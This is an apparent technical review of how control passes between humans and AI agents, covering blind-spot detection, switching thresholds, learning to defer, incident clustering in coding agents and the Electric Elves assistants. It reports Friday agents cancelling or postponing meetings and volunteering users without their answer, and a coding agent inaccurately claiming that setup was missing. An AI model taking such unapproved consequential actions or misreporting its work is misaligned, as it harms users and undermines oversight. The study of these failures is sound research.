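They compared the method with an agent acting alone, a human acting alone and what they call the "optimal" hand-off, a separate program that chooses between the human and the agent at each step. That program learned by trial and error in the real world, with access to the rewards, which the method lacks.

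In Catcher, the researchers varied how many of the blind spots belonged to the agent while keeping the total share of blind spots constant. The method earned almost as much reward as the optimal hand-off and much more than either the agent or the human alone. It gave the agent control more often than the optimal hand-off did, because it hands control to the human only when a feature the agent ignores seems to matter.

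The driving results were similar, except that rewards fell as the agent's blind spots became more common, even with good hand-offs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that the roads with more blind spots were also harder. With too many ambulances around the car, there may be no safe action for either party, in which case correctly predicting a blind spot doesn't help.

Another test shows why Step 1 is needed. The researchers ran a version of the method that skipped it and used every available feature. In the driving test, trees were green in the simulator but red in the demo and real worlds, so red trees were present whenever the agent's blind-spot labels appeared. This version learned to associate red trees with agent blind spots. Because all real roads had red trees, it always put the human in control and did only as well as the human alone. The full method did not use tree color and,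 given enough demonstrations, matched the optimal hand-off in both games.

The paper reports its results as curves of average reward, without a table of values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences between them. The experiments also used a program in place of a human. *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, the MIT computer science laboratory's account of the 2018 and 2019 papers, names work on cars and robots with real human feedback as the next step.

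The experiments also satisfied most of the method's assumptions by design. The features included an exact ambulance detector, and the agent's important errors came from a feature it had never needed in training. This is a fair way to check that the steps work together, but it doesn't show how quickly performance falls when the assumptions are only roughly true.

### Why it beat the "optimal" hand-off

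In the last experiment, the human in the driving test also made random mistakes outside her blind spots. Every policy that relied on her did worse as these mistakes became more frequent, but the method's performance fell the least, and it overtook the optimal hand-off.

It could do so because the optimal hand-off was optimal only for a human who makes no random mistakes. On a road where both parties drive well, either choice is equally good under that baseline, so it may often give control to the human. If she then starts making random mistakes, the baseline doesn't change how it assigns control.

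Suppose a human errs in 20 per cent of her decisions, and that of 100 decisions, 10 are near ambulances, 10 are near trucks and 80 are on ordinary roads. If the baseline gives her the ambulances and half of the ordinary decisions, she makes 50 decisions and errs in 10 on average. The 2019 method would ideally give her only the ambulances, so she would err in 2 on average. A baseline trained with the error-prone human would have learned to do the same. The result is therefore evidence that the method tolerates an unreliable human, but not that it outperforms the best possible hand-off policy.

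Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the method's tolerance partly to the unexplained mismatches, which stop it from giving both parties an equal chance of control on ordinary roads. But their rule gives the agent control when there is a tie, so if both forests returned 0 on an ordinary road, the agent would drive even if the method had ignored the human's slips. Some of the benefit may therefore come from how the rule breaks ties, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

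### When both parties are probably wrong

If $p_a=0.70$ and $p_h=0.72$, the rule lets the agent act. The agent is slightly less likely than the human to have a blind spot, but either choice will probably end in an error. The rule would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.01 and 0.03, because it depends only on which one is lower. It has no third option, such as slowing the car down.

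The paper excludes shared blind spots. If there were none, the two probabilities could not add up to more than 1, but here they add up to 1.42. If both forests are right, the chance of a shared blind spot is therefore at least 42 per cent. A designer could have the car act cautiously whenever the sum exceeds 1.

Such a warning could work for an ambulance driving between trucks. The labelling rules never mark a state as a blind spot for both parties, so the forests have no examples of one. But the agent's forest may respond to the ambulance and the human's to the trucks, so both probabilities could be high.

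The method would not work if both parties ignored the same feature. If neither the agent nor the human pays attention to cyclists, they will tend to act alike near them, and the method will label those states as safe for both. Step 1 won't find the missing feature either, since cyclists don't affect how the human drives. The forests might then return 0.03 and 0.04 beside a cyclist, and the agent would drive on without warning.

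### When the decisive feature is not on the list

The method can learn only from the features it is given. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this, but say the list of features doesn't have to be complete as long as some of them correlate with the errors.

They also argue that mistakes should tend to be on the safe side. Unsafe actions are generally a subset of suboptimal ones, so a program that predicts every disagreement will flag more states than are dangerous. The argument is reasonable if the disagreements are visible and count against the agent. But if the decisive feature is missing from the list, the method may detect no disagreement, or may count it against the human.

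Suppose nothing in the car's data distinguishes ambulances from vans. The clone uses the same data, so it has to predict one action for both. If most of the vehicles behind the human were vans, it predicts that she stays in lane, as the agent does, and the method labels the state safe for both. If most were ambulances, it predicts that she moves over. The agent would still stay in lane, but no missing feature is active, so the method treats her correct action as a slip. In both cases the agent keeps control when an ambulance is behind the car. In the second, the method also rates the human as less reliable, although only she can recognise an ambulance.

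Competence-aware systems, which learn from human feedback how much autonomy to use in each situation, have the same problem. According to *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020), feedback that is consistent to the human can look random to a system that lacks the features the human bases it on. The system still settles on the best level of autonomy its model supports, but its competence may be low.

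*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) proposes that when feedback looks inconsistent or random, the system should search for a feature, or a combination of features, that the human uses and its own model leaves out, and add the most likely one. The 2019 method also looks for features the human uses, but only once, at the start, and it treats any remaining disagreements as her mistakes. It would be safer to check those disagreements for a pattern first. If they keep occurring on the same stretch of road, for instance, she is probably reacting to something there.

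Agents built on deep learning may not have a ready-made list of high-level features, because they often learn directly from raw images. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest building a library of such features from trained image models, such as a car detector, and reusing it across applications. This would supply the list, but the list would still omit ambulances if the library had no ambulance detector.

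### What later researchers tested

The 2019 labels do not distinguish a human blind spot from a random slip. The Generative Error Model, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2021, separates the two, but it cannot directly replace those labels because it needs an observer who knows the best action in every state. In the 2019 setting, that information is available only inside the simulator.

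*Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a manager that chooses between a simulated human driver and an AI driver, both prone to error. The manager doesn't see the drivers' rewards or policies. It steps in only when the car breaks a constraint, such as a limit on speed or on distance to other vehicles, and then picks a driver, who may be the one already in control. It loses reward each time it steps in, so it learns to pick drivers who will stay within the limits.

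In some cases, this manager raised performance to about 187 per cent of what the better driver achieved alone. The largest gains came when the drivers were about equally good and their difficulties depended on a mixture of conditions. When one driver was clearly better, the manager mostly learned to rely on that driver. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems* (2023), included a case in which bad weather impaired both drivers and the AI also had trouble with colour. The manager learned to pick the driver more likely to succeed in the conditions and to avoid immediate changes of driver.

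These results support the idea that a third program can take advantage of drivers having different weaknesses, but the manager had a reward signal, which the 2019 method lacks. It could try a driver and adjust its choices based on how the drive went, which would be dangerous on a real road. The 2024 tests used a two-dimensional simulation without real people, and Fuchs and colleagues compared their manager only with single drivers and a manager that chose at random.

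In a larger test, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when a "novice" agent should hand control to an expert and when it should take control back. The 19 environments were grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks. The novice had mastered its training tasks but then faced unfamiliar ones, alongside an expert it had never worked with. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the score for each step the expert took, and they tested every method across a range of penalty sizes.

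Danesh and colleagues found that no method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. One of the strongest methods handed control to the expert at random with a fixed probability, and it beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. They also trained a hand-off policy with full access to the expert and the test tasks, to estimate what was achievable. Using that kind of training to propose policies substantially improved results in 10 environments. They conclude that rules based on a single score, such as the agent's confidence, are often too simple.

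Random hand-offs are less promising for the pair in the 2019 paper. A coin toss roughly averages the two parties' error rates, so it will usually do worse than the better party alone. Random hand-offs work better when the expert is good at everything and the only question is how much of her time to use. That was true in this test, because the researchers had trained most of the simulated experts on the test tasks and used a purpose-built program for the others. The test therefore covers the agent's blind spots but not the human's.

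The test does support the 2019 design's choice to give its forests features of the road as input rather than the agent's confidence. Among the policies trained with full access, those that could see the environment did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those that saw only the novice's internal signals. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't learn useful information about its own uncertainty in a form that is easy to extract.

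## Weighing errors, attention and switching

The 2019 rule gives control to whichever party is less likely to have a blind spot. Choosing the party with the lower error probability minimizes expected loss if four conditions hold: an error does the same harm whoever makes it, using the human's attention adds no loss, switching adds no loss, and who acts now doesn't affect later steps. Each party's expected loss is then proportional to its error probability, with the same constant for both.

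In an invented example that meets all four conditions, a car's agent errs with probability $p$ at each step and the human errs with probability 0.5 per cent. An error by either causes a loss of 100. The human's expected loss is therefore 0.5 a step and the agent's is $100p$, so the agent should hand over control when $p$ is above 0.5 per cent and take it back when $p$ is below that. Few real tasks meet all four conditions, and the best hand-off rule changes as each one fails.

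### Unequal stakes and the price of attention

If the human errs in 5 per cent of steps but each of her errors costs only 10, her expected error cost is still 0.5 a step. The agent should therefore hand over when $p$ exceeds 0.5 per cent, whereas a rule that compares only probabilities would wait until $p$ reached 5 per cent.

Driving also takes up her attention, so she can't do other work. If we count this as a loss of 1 a step, the total loss with her in control is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 a step, and the threshold rises to 1.5 per cent. When $p$ is between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, she would drive better than the agent, but the improvement is worth less than her time.

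The burden of interrupting a person can change from moment to moment. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that can refer questions to human experts with limited capacity, so the burden of a referral depends on the current situation. Similarly, if a remote operator is already helping another car, the burden of interrupting her might be 6 instead of 1, and the threshold would then be 6.5 per cent.

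A designer who can't price each step can set a budget instead. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) starts a task with a cheap model and permanently hands it to a stronger model once a score passes a threshold. It uses the threshold that gives the most successes on development data within the budget. This is simpler than sharing control with a driver, because the first model never has to take control back.

### The gap between handing over and taking back

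Suppose each switch, in either direction, adds a loss of 1, and the hand-off rule is based only on the next step. If the agent is in control, the loss is $100p$ if it stays in control and 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 if it hands over, so it should hand over only when $p$ exceeds 2.5 per cent. If the human is in control, the loss is 1.5 if she stays in control and $100p+1$ if she gives control back, so the agent should take control back only when $p$ is below 0.5 per cent.

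| What has a cost | Agent hands over above | Agent takes control back below |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Errors and attention | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Errors, attention and switching | 2.5% | 0.5% |

In general, if an agent error costs $C$, the human's expected error cost is $h$, her attention costs $m$ and a switch costs $k$, the thresholds are

$$p_{\text{over}}=\frac{h+m+k}{C},\qquad p_{\text{back}}=\frac{h+m-k}{C}$$

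Between the two thresholds, whoever is in control keeps it. Suppose $p$ alternates between 1.2 and 1.8 per cent as trucks pass. With a single threshold of 1.5 per cent, control would change hands at every step. The average loss from errors and attention would be 1.35 a step, and switching would add 1, for a total of 2.35. If either party kept control throughout, the average loss would be only 1.5 a step. The two-threshold rule keeps the same party in control because $p$ stays between 0.5 and 2.5 per cent.

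However, a rule that looks only one step ahead sets the thresholds too far apart if the risk lasts. If $p$ stays at 2 per cent for ten steps, leaving the agent in control costs 20 and handing over costs 16, but the one-step rule never hands over. When the risk stays constant for $n$ steps, the cost of one switch is spread over all of them, so the thresholds become 1.5 per cent plus or minus $1/n$ percentage points, or 1.6 and 1.4 per cent for ten steps. If a switch cost 2, the one-step rule's take-back threshold would be below zero, so the agent would never regain control, even on an empty road.

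SafeDAgger predicts how far the robot's action will differ from the human's and uses the same threshold to switch control in either direction. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds a second, lower threshold for returning control to the robot. It hands control to the human when the predicted difference exceeds the first threshold. Once she is acting, it can compare her actual action with the robot's proposal, and it returns control only when that difference falls below the second. Control engineers call the gap between the two thresholds a hysteresis band.

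Hoque and colleagues measure the human's burden as the time she spends switching plus the time she spends acting. Each takeover involves two switches. If a switch takes $L$ units of time and an action takes one, 10 takeovers of 2 actions each take $20L+20$ units, and 2 takeovers of 10 actions each take $4L+20$. With $L=5$, the same 20 actions take 120 units in the first case and 40 in the second.

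On three simulated tasks with a program as the supervisor, LazyDAgger switched 60 per cent less often than SafeDAgger on average and performed about as well as the best earlier methods. In a simulated cloth-smoothing task it also switched less often, but the supervisor had to take more actions. Reducing switches at the expense of more supervisor actions is worthwhile only if each switch takes long enough. *AURA* (2026), a study of shared control in city navigation, reports a similar trade-off in 29 scenarios. When the researchers assumed that a person stayed in control for longer after each takeover, there were fewer takeovers, but the person spent more time in control overall.

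Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, tested separate thresholds with a human operator and a real two-armed robot. Their program compares what the cameras show and what the robot is about to do with a memory of successful runs. It hands control to the operator after two poor matches in a row and returns it to the robot after two good matches. To keep control, the robot's match on each of two measures has to be better than the worst 5 per cent recorded in expert demonstrations, but it has to beat the worst 30 per cent to regain control.

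The researchers used the operator's corrections to retrain the robot. After two rounds with automatic switching, the robot succeeded in 80.0 per cent of unassisted attempts on seven tasks, and the operator had spent an average of 122.9 seconds in control per task. When the operator chose when to switch, the figures were 68.6 per cent and 179.9 seconds, although manual switching did slightly better on two of the tasks. These results show that automatic switching collected more useful training data, but they do not show that the robot was safer while it shared control with the operator.

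A smaller test measured hand-offs while a robot tried to open a box, in ten normal attempts and in ten where the researchers had moved the box by 5 cm. AutoIntervene made every necessary transfer and no unnecessary ones. A monitor with a single novelty threshold interrupted nine of the ten normal attempts. After it returned control to the robot, a small rise in novelty could immediately send control back to the operator.

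LazyDAgger has two thresholds but also did badly. It missed most of the failures. After the takeovers it did trigger, it never returned control when it should have, because the robot's proposals still differed too much from the operator's actions while she was correcting the failure. A gap between the thresholds therefore helps only if the signal falls once the failure has been corrected. Tang and Zhi adapted the rival monitors to their robot and don't state how many people operated it, so the comparison may not hold for other robots or operators.

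### Stopping or slowing down

When the human and the agent are both likely to err, a third option, such as slowing down, can be better than leaving either in control. Designers can assign this option a penalty, as they do for human and agent control. Suppose slowing down has a penalty of 5 per step, for the delay and the risk of confusing other drivers. Human control on an ordinary road has a penalty of at most 2.5, so slowing down is never the best choice there.

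Now suppose an ambulance is driving between trucks. The agent's error probability is 30 per cent, so leaving it in control has an expected loss of 30. The human's expected loss from errors rises from 0.5 to 12, and adding attention and the switch brings the total for handing over to 14. Slowing down has a loss of 5, the lowest of the three.

Stopping can be dangerous. A car that stops in a fast lane at night may have a 20 per cent chance of being hit by another vehicle. If a collision counts as 100 units of harm, stopping has an expected harm of at least 20, so handing over, at 14, is better. If an ambulance is directly behind, stopping blocks it, which is the error that the hand-off was meant to prevent. Some machines, such as a fixed-wing aircraft in flight, can't stop at all. The harm assigned to stopping therefore has to depend on the situation, and the program that estimates it can have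 blind spots too. For example, a program that doesn't recognise ambulances will rate stopping in front of one as safe.

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) analyse when an agent that imitates an expert should stop partway through a task. The agent has full demonstrations from its training environment, but from the new environment it has only recordings of the situations the expert went through, without the expert's actions. For example, an agent learning to drive might have complete driving records from one city but only dashcam footage from another.

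Usually, several policies fit the training demonstrations equally well. The method picks one to act and a small set of others as "validators". The agent continues as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. This is meant to stop the agent before it does something the expert would not have done, even though nobody knows which policy is the expert's.

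A few validators are enough. Suppose we draw 20 validators and one "challenger" at random from the same collection of policies. Each of the 21 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy, so the chance that the challenger disagrees before all the validators is at most 1 in 21. The paper uses this argument to prove that there is a suitable way to choose small validator sets, whichever fitting policy is the expert's. When costs are sparse, the number of demonstrations the method needs doesn't grow with the length of the task. If an older one-step method were applied separately at each step, that number would grow with the square of the length.

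This method has an advantage over a simple measure of disagreement because the designer can use the dashcam footage to choose validators that disagree in situations the expert actually meets. If the footage shows ambulances, a policy that reacts to flashing lights may become a validator. But if no policy in the collection reacts to the lights, the validators will all agree and the car will keep driving.

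Goel and colleagues' main measure counts only losses that occur before the agent stops. If a car stops in a fast lane and another vehicle hits it a moment later, the crash is not counted. Their guarantee is therefore useful where the agent can stop safely, such as by pulling over before a snowstorm gets worse. Elsewhere, the designer has to add the losses that follow the stop.

### Planning over a whole sequence

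The last condition to drop is that who acts now doesn't affect later steps. Suppose the agent is in control, and its error probability is 2 per cent now and 5 per cent at the next and final step. The one-step rule keeps the agent in control now, for a loss of 2, and hands over at the next step, for a loss of 2.5, giving a total of 4.5. Handing over immediately gives a loss of 2.5 now and 1.5 at the next step, a total of 4, so the human should take over now because she would have to at the next step anyway.

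Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, extended this reasoning to longer tasks with a *two-layer Markov decision process*. In the first layer, the hand-off policy chooses who acts, and that party picks an action according to its own policy. In the second layer, the action changes the state of the world. Over a task of $L$ steps, the total cost is

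$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big[g(s_t,a_t)+m(d_t)+k(d_{t-1},d_t)\Big]$$

Here $d_t$ is the party in control at step $t$. The environment cost $g$ penalizes the consequences of the action, such as a collision. The control cost $m$ penalizes what it takes to have that party in control, such as the human's attention. The switching cost $k$ is zero if the same party was in control at the previous step.

If the designer knows how the road changes and how both parties drive, *dynamic programming* gives the best hand-off policy. It starts at the last step and works backwards. Let $v_t(s,d)$ be the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards, in state $s$, when party $d$ was in control until now:

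$$v_t(s,d)=\min_{d'}\Big[m(d')+k(d,d')+\sum_a p_{d'}(a\mid s)\Big(g(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',d')\Big)\Big]$$

The formula compares the parties $d'$ who could take the next action by adding, for each one, the cost of giving that party control, the average cost of the actions that party might take, and the lowest expected cost of all later steps. In the two-step example, the calculation starts with the final step, which costs 2.5 if the agent was in control before it and 1.5 if the human was. The choice at the first step is then between 2 + 2.5 with the agent and 2.5 + 1.5 with the human.

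Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (2010), had earlier made the human's attention part of the state in their model. Attention rises one level at a time, and the human can take control only at the highest level, so the robot has to request attention before it reaches difficult ground. In their example, a robot takes pictures at three places on a 7 by 7 grid, where some cells are hard for it to cross alone. The best plan accounts for the burden on the human of attending to the robot along the way, as well as the burden of driving it.

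Banik and Hovakimyan tested optimal switching on a simulated drone that had to descend to a target height in 30 steps. The simulated human reached the target quickly but at a high cost, while the autonomous controller was slower but had a lower cost. Over 1,000 runs, the average cost was 40.5 with optimal switching, 43.2 with the human alone and 45.6 with the autonomous controller alone. Switching therefore reduced the cost by 6 and 11 per cent, although Banik and Hovakimyan claim 35 and 47 per cent in their conclusion.

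A rule that put the human in control whenever the drone was more than a fixed distance from its target state had a cost of 55.3, higher than with either party alone. The rule switched at the wrong moments because it used only the current error and left out the cost of switching, the chance that the human would actually take over, and what would happen afterwards. Its single threshold did not cause rapid switching, since it switched 0.92 times per run and the optimal policy switched 1.8 times.

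### Learning how both parties drive

A designer rarely knows how a particular person drives. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues therefore also proposed an algorithm, UCRL2-MC, that learns while the two parties share control. It repeats four steps:

1. From the records so far, estimate how often each driver takes each action in each state, and how the road changes after each action.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate. The margins shrink as the records grow.
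3. Find the hand-off policy that would have the lowest cost if everything within these margins turned out as well as possible.
4. Use this policy for one drive, and add what happened to the records.

The optimism in step 3 makes the algorithm try drivers it has little data on. If the human has rarely driven in heavy traffic, the margins around her estimated behaviour are wide, so her best case looks very good, and the algorithm gives her control and observes how she drives. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real road it means giving a driver control in heavy traffic because nobody knows how she will do.

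UCRL2-MC builds on UCRL2, a general learning algorithm that would treat a change in the road and the driver's choice of action as a single event. UCRL2-MC keeps these separate, so it can use every drive to improve its model of the road, whoever was in control, and then reuse that model for a new driver.

The researchers prove a limit on the algorithm's *regret*, which is how much more it costs in total than the best hand-off policy for the same two drivers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming that there are fewer drivers than states, the regret after $T$ steps is at most on the order of

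$$L\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. If $T$ becomes four times as large, this limit only doubles, so the limit on the average regret per step halves. In the long run, the algorithm does almost as well as if it had known both drivers from the start.

The bound is much less informative about any drive that a designer could run. The driving test below has about 1,900 states, 3 actions and 200,000 steps, split into drives of 10 steps each. With the unstated constants set to 1, the expression comes to about 14 million, which is more than the worst possible environment cost over all 200,000 steps, 2 million. The bound also compares the algorithm only with the best use of these two drivers, so if neither notices cyclists, the algorithm can have no regret even though the car still hits them.

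In the driving test, a car moves forward through a grid with three lanes. At each step it can go left, straight or right, and it receives a penalty of 0 for landing on road, 2 for grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for another car. In heavy traffic, 20 per cent of cells contain a car. The machine driver trained on drives that started with no traffic, so it was near-optimal on empty roads but did badly in heavy traffic. The simulated human sees every obstacle but misjudges each cell's penalty by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 2. She would choose grass over road about 24 per cent of the time, but would choose a cell with a car over road only about once in 5,000 times.

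After 20,000 drives, the algorithm had learned to leave the machine in control in low traffic and to switch to the human when traffic increased. When human control and switching carried no penalty, it used the human more often in heavy traffic. Its regret grew more and more slowly, whereas regret grew at a constant rate for the human alone and the machine alone. But UCRL2 did about as well, so the test with one pair of drivers gave no evidence that treating the driver and the road separately was useful.

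The difference appeared with ten pairs, each combining the same machine with a human of different reliability. Across 5,000 drives per pair, UCRL2-MC had much less regret than UCRL2 because it shared what it learned about the road among all ten pairs. The paper shows these results as curves, without totals.

All this assumes that each party's policy stays the same however often control switches, so that a human who has just taken control drives as well as one who has been driving for ten minutes. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false for people, and suggest that their results would extend to drivers whose behaviour changes smoothly. The switching cost can partly account for the lost readiness, but it is the same for an easy takeover and a dangerous one.

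More recent work on learning to defer has begun to relax these assumptions. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) covers experts whose performance changes over time, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* covers feedback that arrives late and only for the questions the program referred to an expert. Designers also need records of how people share control. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines measures of this for web agents, including how often users step in and how often the agent acts again afterwards.

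### When failures come in clusters

A language model that has just made a mistake may be more likely to make another, as Sinha and colleagues found in their tests of long tasks. The agent's error probability then depends on its recent history as well as the current situation. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a script at the wrong location. About three minutes later, the agent reported that part of the project's setup was missing, although it had already inspected a file that contained that part.

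Their model represents such clusters with a *Hawkes process*, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. For each type of incident $i$, the rate at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_i(t)=\mu_i+(1-e_t)\,H_i(t)$$

$\mu_i$ is a constant background rate, and $H_i$ adds up the fading effects of past incidents. The human's checking effort $e_t$ ranges from 0 to 1 and reduces the effect of past incidents but not the background rate. In the simulations, the background rates for the two types total 0.6 incidents per unit of time. If recent incidents have added 1.0, the total rate is 1.6 without checking and 0.7 with an effort of 0.9.

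The supervisor can let the AI work alone, with almost no checking, or put a human in charge who still receives the AI's suggestions. Human control has a fixed cost of 3.25 per unit of time, and AI control has a fixed cost of 1.5. Checking costs extra, and each switch costs 0.20. The model also assumes that the supervisor sees every incident at once and that checking works as the formula describes.

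The supervisor controls how quickly a switch is likely to happen but not its exact moment. With full information, the best switching rate is

$$\nu=\frac{\text{gain from switching}-0.20}{0.30}$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 4. If the gain is less than 0.20 in either direction, nobody switches, which is again a gap between handing over and taking back. With a gain of 0.5, the rate is 1 and the average wait is one unit of time. Even at the maximum rate the average wait is a quarter of a unit, so this is unsuitable as an emergency stop, as Yan and colleagues point out.

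They trained a program to choose the switching rates and the human's work and checking effort. Its input includes a fading memory of past incidents. In an example run, the takeover rate rises after incidents under AI control. During quiet periods under human control, checking falls and the rate of handing back to the AI rises. The table shows average scores over 4,096 simulated runs from each starting point. Higher scores, closer to zero, are better.

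| Policy | AI in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| AI throughout | −98.13 | – |
| Human throughout | – | −96.03 |
| Learned switching without the memory | −94.95 | −97.22 |
| Learned switching with the memory | −93.61 | −94.68 |
| Approximately best switching with full information | −93.26 | −94.23 |

When the human started in control, switching without the memory was worse than never switching. But the memory didn't help two other learning algorithms the researchers tried, so the benefit may depend on how the program learns. The scores for each method come from a single trained program, so another training run could give a different result.

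The amount of human control depended heavily on how strongly incidents caused one another. When the AI started in control, the human worked 0.9 per cent of the time with this effect at half its usual strength, 46.4 per cent at the usual strength and 73.6 per cent at one and a half times the usual strength. The average number of incidents fell slightly, from 5.6 at the weakest setting to 5.1 at the strongest, because the human was in control for longer. Raising the human's fixed cost from 75 to 125 per cent of its usual level cut the time she was in control from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent.

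When the researchers raised the penalty for switching from half to twice its usual level, control tended to stay where it began. The human's share of the time in control rose from 58 to 82 per cent when she started in control, and fell slightly, from 45 to 43 per cent, when the AI started.

A cluster of errors doesn't always justify a takeover, because the extra risk may soon pass. In the driving example, suppose an error raises the agent's error probability to 3.5 per cent, after which it falls to 1.9, 1.1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 per cent, whoever is driving. Under the one-step rule, the human takes over at 3.5 per cent and hands back at 0.4 per cent. She drives for five steps, and the total loss is 9.5, including both switches. If the agent had stayed in control for those steps, the loss would have been 7.7. The best plan is for the human to drive for two steps and then hand back, which brings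 the total for the five steps to 7.3. If her checking made the risk fall faster, a takeover would be worth more.

Yan and colleagues used records of real agents to test whether past incidents help predict new ones. They reviewed 163 sessions by coding agents and tested predictions on 78 of them, which contained 52 incidents. Adding the incident history to a model that already used the context and the age of the session improved its predictions. It also helped in a second set of 950 agent runs. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and their incident labels are provisional.

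These records support the assumption that incidents cluster, but they include no cases where someone switched control in response to the model. So they can't show that human checks would have broken up the clusters, and the simulated benefits of taking over depend on that effect.

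## Transfers that take time or go unanswered

Most of the rules in the previous section pass control at once to someone who is sure to act. But a person may be away from her desk, out of range or busy with another machine, and even when she answers, she may need time before she can act well. A hand-off policy must therefore also specify how long to wait and what to do if she never answers.

### Why one transfer is not enough

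Scerri and colleagues ran into this problem with Electric Elves, a group of software assistants they built for their own research group at the University of Southern California. Each user had an assistant, called Friday, that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Its most frequent and hardest decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, and Friday could ask her through her workstation or a mobile device. But while it waited for her reply, her colleagues might already be sitting in the meeting room.

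The first version learned from users' past choices. One decision tree picked an action, and a second decided whether Friday should take that action or ask the user. Whenever Friday asked, it waited indefinitely, so colleagues turned up and wasted their time waiting for an answer that never came. The researchers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided alone. This helped, but once the assistants were running around the clock they made some serious mistakes:

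- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its user didn't answer within five minutes.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after five minutes without an answer.

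Two of these mistakes came straight after a time-out. Friday had asked because it was not good at the decision, and it was no better at it after five minutes without an answer. Waiting forever and always giving up after five minutes are both fixed rules, and neither accounts for how much harm a late or wrong decision would do. Deciding late about lunch does little harm compared with deciding wrongly about a meeting with the director.

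Scerri and colleagues replaced the time limit with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that continues until someone makes the decision. Each step either gives the decision to someone or changes the arrangements with other people to allow more time. The steps are written as letters, with H for the human, A for the agent and D for a change such as postponing the meeting. In H(5)A, the agent asks the human and decides alone if the human hasn't answered within five minutes. In HDHA, the agent asks, postpones the meeting if there is no answer, gives the human more time and decides alone if there is still no answer. Because the agent can take control back, it can make use of someone who decides very well but is often unavailable.

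### How long to wait

In the researchers' model, the value of a decision is its expected quality minus the cost of the delay before it. Let $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ be the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and $W(t)$ the total cost of delay up to time $t$. Let $p(t)$ be the probability density of a reply at time $t$, and $S(T)$ the probability that no reply has come by time $T$. If the agent asks the human and takes the decision back at time $T$, the expected value is

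$$V(T)=\int_0^T p(t)\,[Q_H-W(t)]\,dt+S(T)\,[Q_A-W(T)]$$

The integral covers the cases in which the human replies in time, and the last term covers the case in which she doesn't. Scerri and colleagues point out that differentiating such an expression gives the best moment for a transfer. Here the derivative is

$$V'(T)=p(T)\,(Q_H-Q_A)-S(T)\,W'(T)$$

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as this is positive. Dividing by $S(T)$ turns $p(T)$ into $r(T)$, the chance per minute of a reply given that none has come so far, and the condition becomes

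$$r(T)\,(Q_H-Q_A)>W'(T)$$

The agent should keep waiting as long as the chance of a reply in the next minute, times the gain from having the human decide, exceeds the loss from another minute's delay.

Suppose the chance of a reply is 10 per cent per minute, the human's decision is worth 4 more than the agent's, and after $t$ minutes delay reduces the value of the outcome by $0.1t$ per minute. The expected gain from waiting another minute is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The loss from delay reaches 0.4 per minute after 4 minutes, so the agent should decide alone at that point. The table compares this time limit with others, treating the 10 per cent as a constant rate.

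| Time limit | Chance that the human decides | Value compared with deciding at once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 33% | +0.70 |
| 5 minutes | 39% | +0.67 |
| 10 minutes | 63% | −0.11 |
| None | 100% | −6.00 |

Even with the best time limit, the agent makes two-thirds of the decisions itself. Setting the limit a minute too long or too short does little harm, but waiting indefinitely for an answer is far worse than never asking.

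A five-minute limit happens to work well in this example but would not in others. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took five minutes on average to reply at their workstations and an hour on a handheld computer. With the same gain and penalty for delay as before, the agent should wait 8 minutes for a user at her workstation and only 40 seconds for one with a handheld. If the decision mattered ten times as much, it should wait 80 minutes for the user at her workstation. The early failures have a similar explanation in the researchers' own model, where a five-minute limit did well when Friday's decisions were about as good as the user's and badly when the user's were ten times better.

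Silence is also evidence about where the human is. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to be at her workstation or out with her handheld. The average chance of a reply in the first minute is then about 11 per cent. Each minute without a reply makes it more likely that she is out, which lowers the chance of a reply in the next minute. The agent should therefore stop waiting after about 3.3 minutes, rather than the 4.3 minutes that would be justified if the chance stayed at 11 per cent.

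The rule considers only what the agent gains and loses by waiting one more moment, so it works if waiting never becomes worthwhile again after it stops being worthwhile. That condition fails when a user is in a lecture for another ten minutes, because her chance of replying is close to zero now but will be high when the lecture ends. The agent then has to compare the total gain and loss from waiting different lengths of time.

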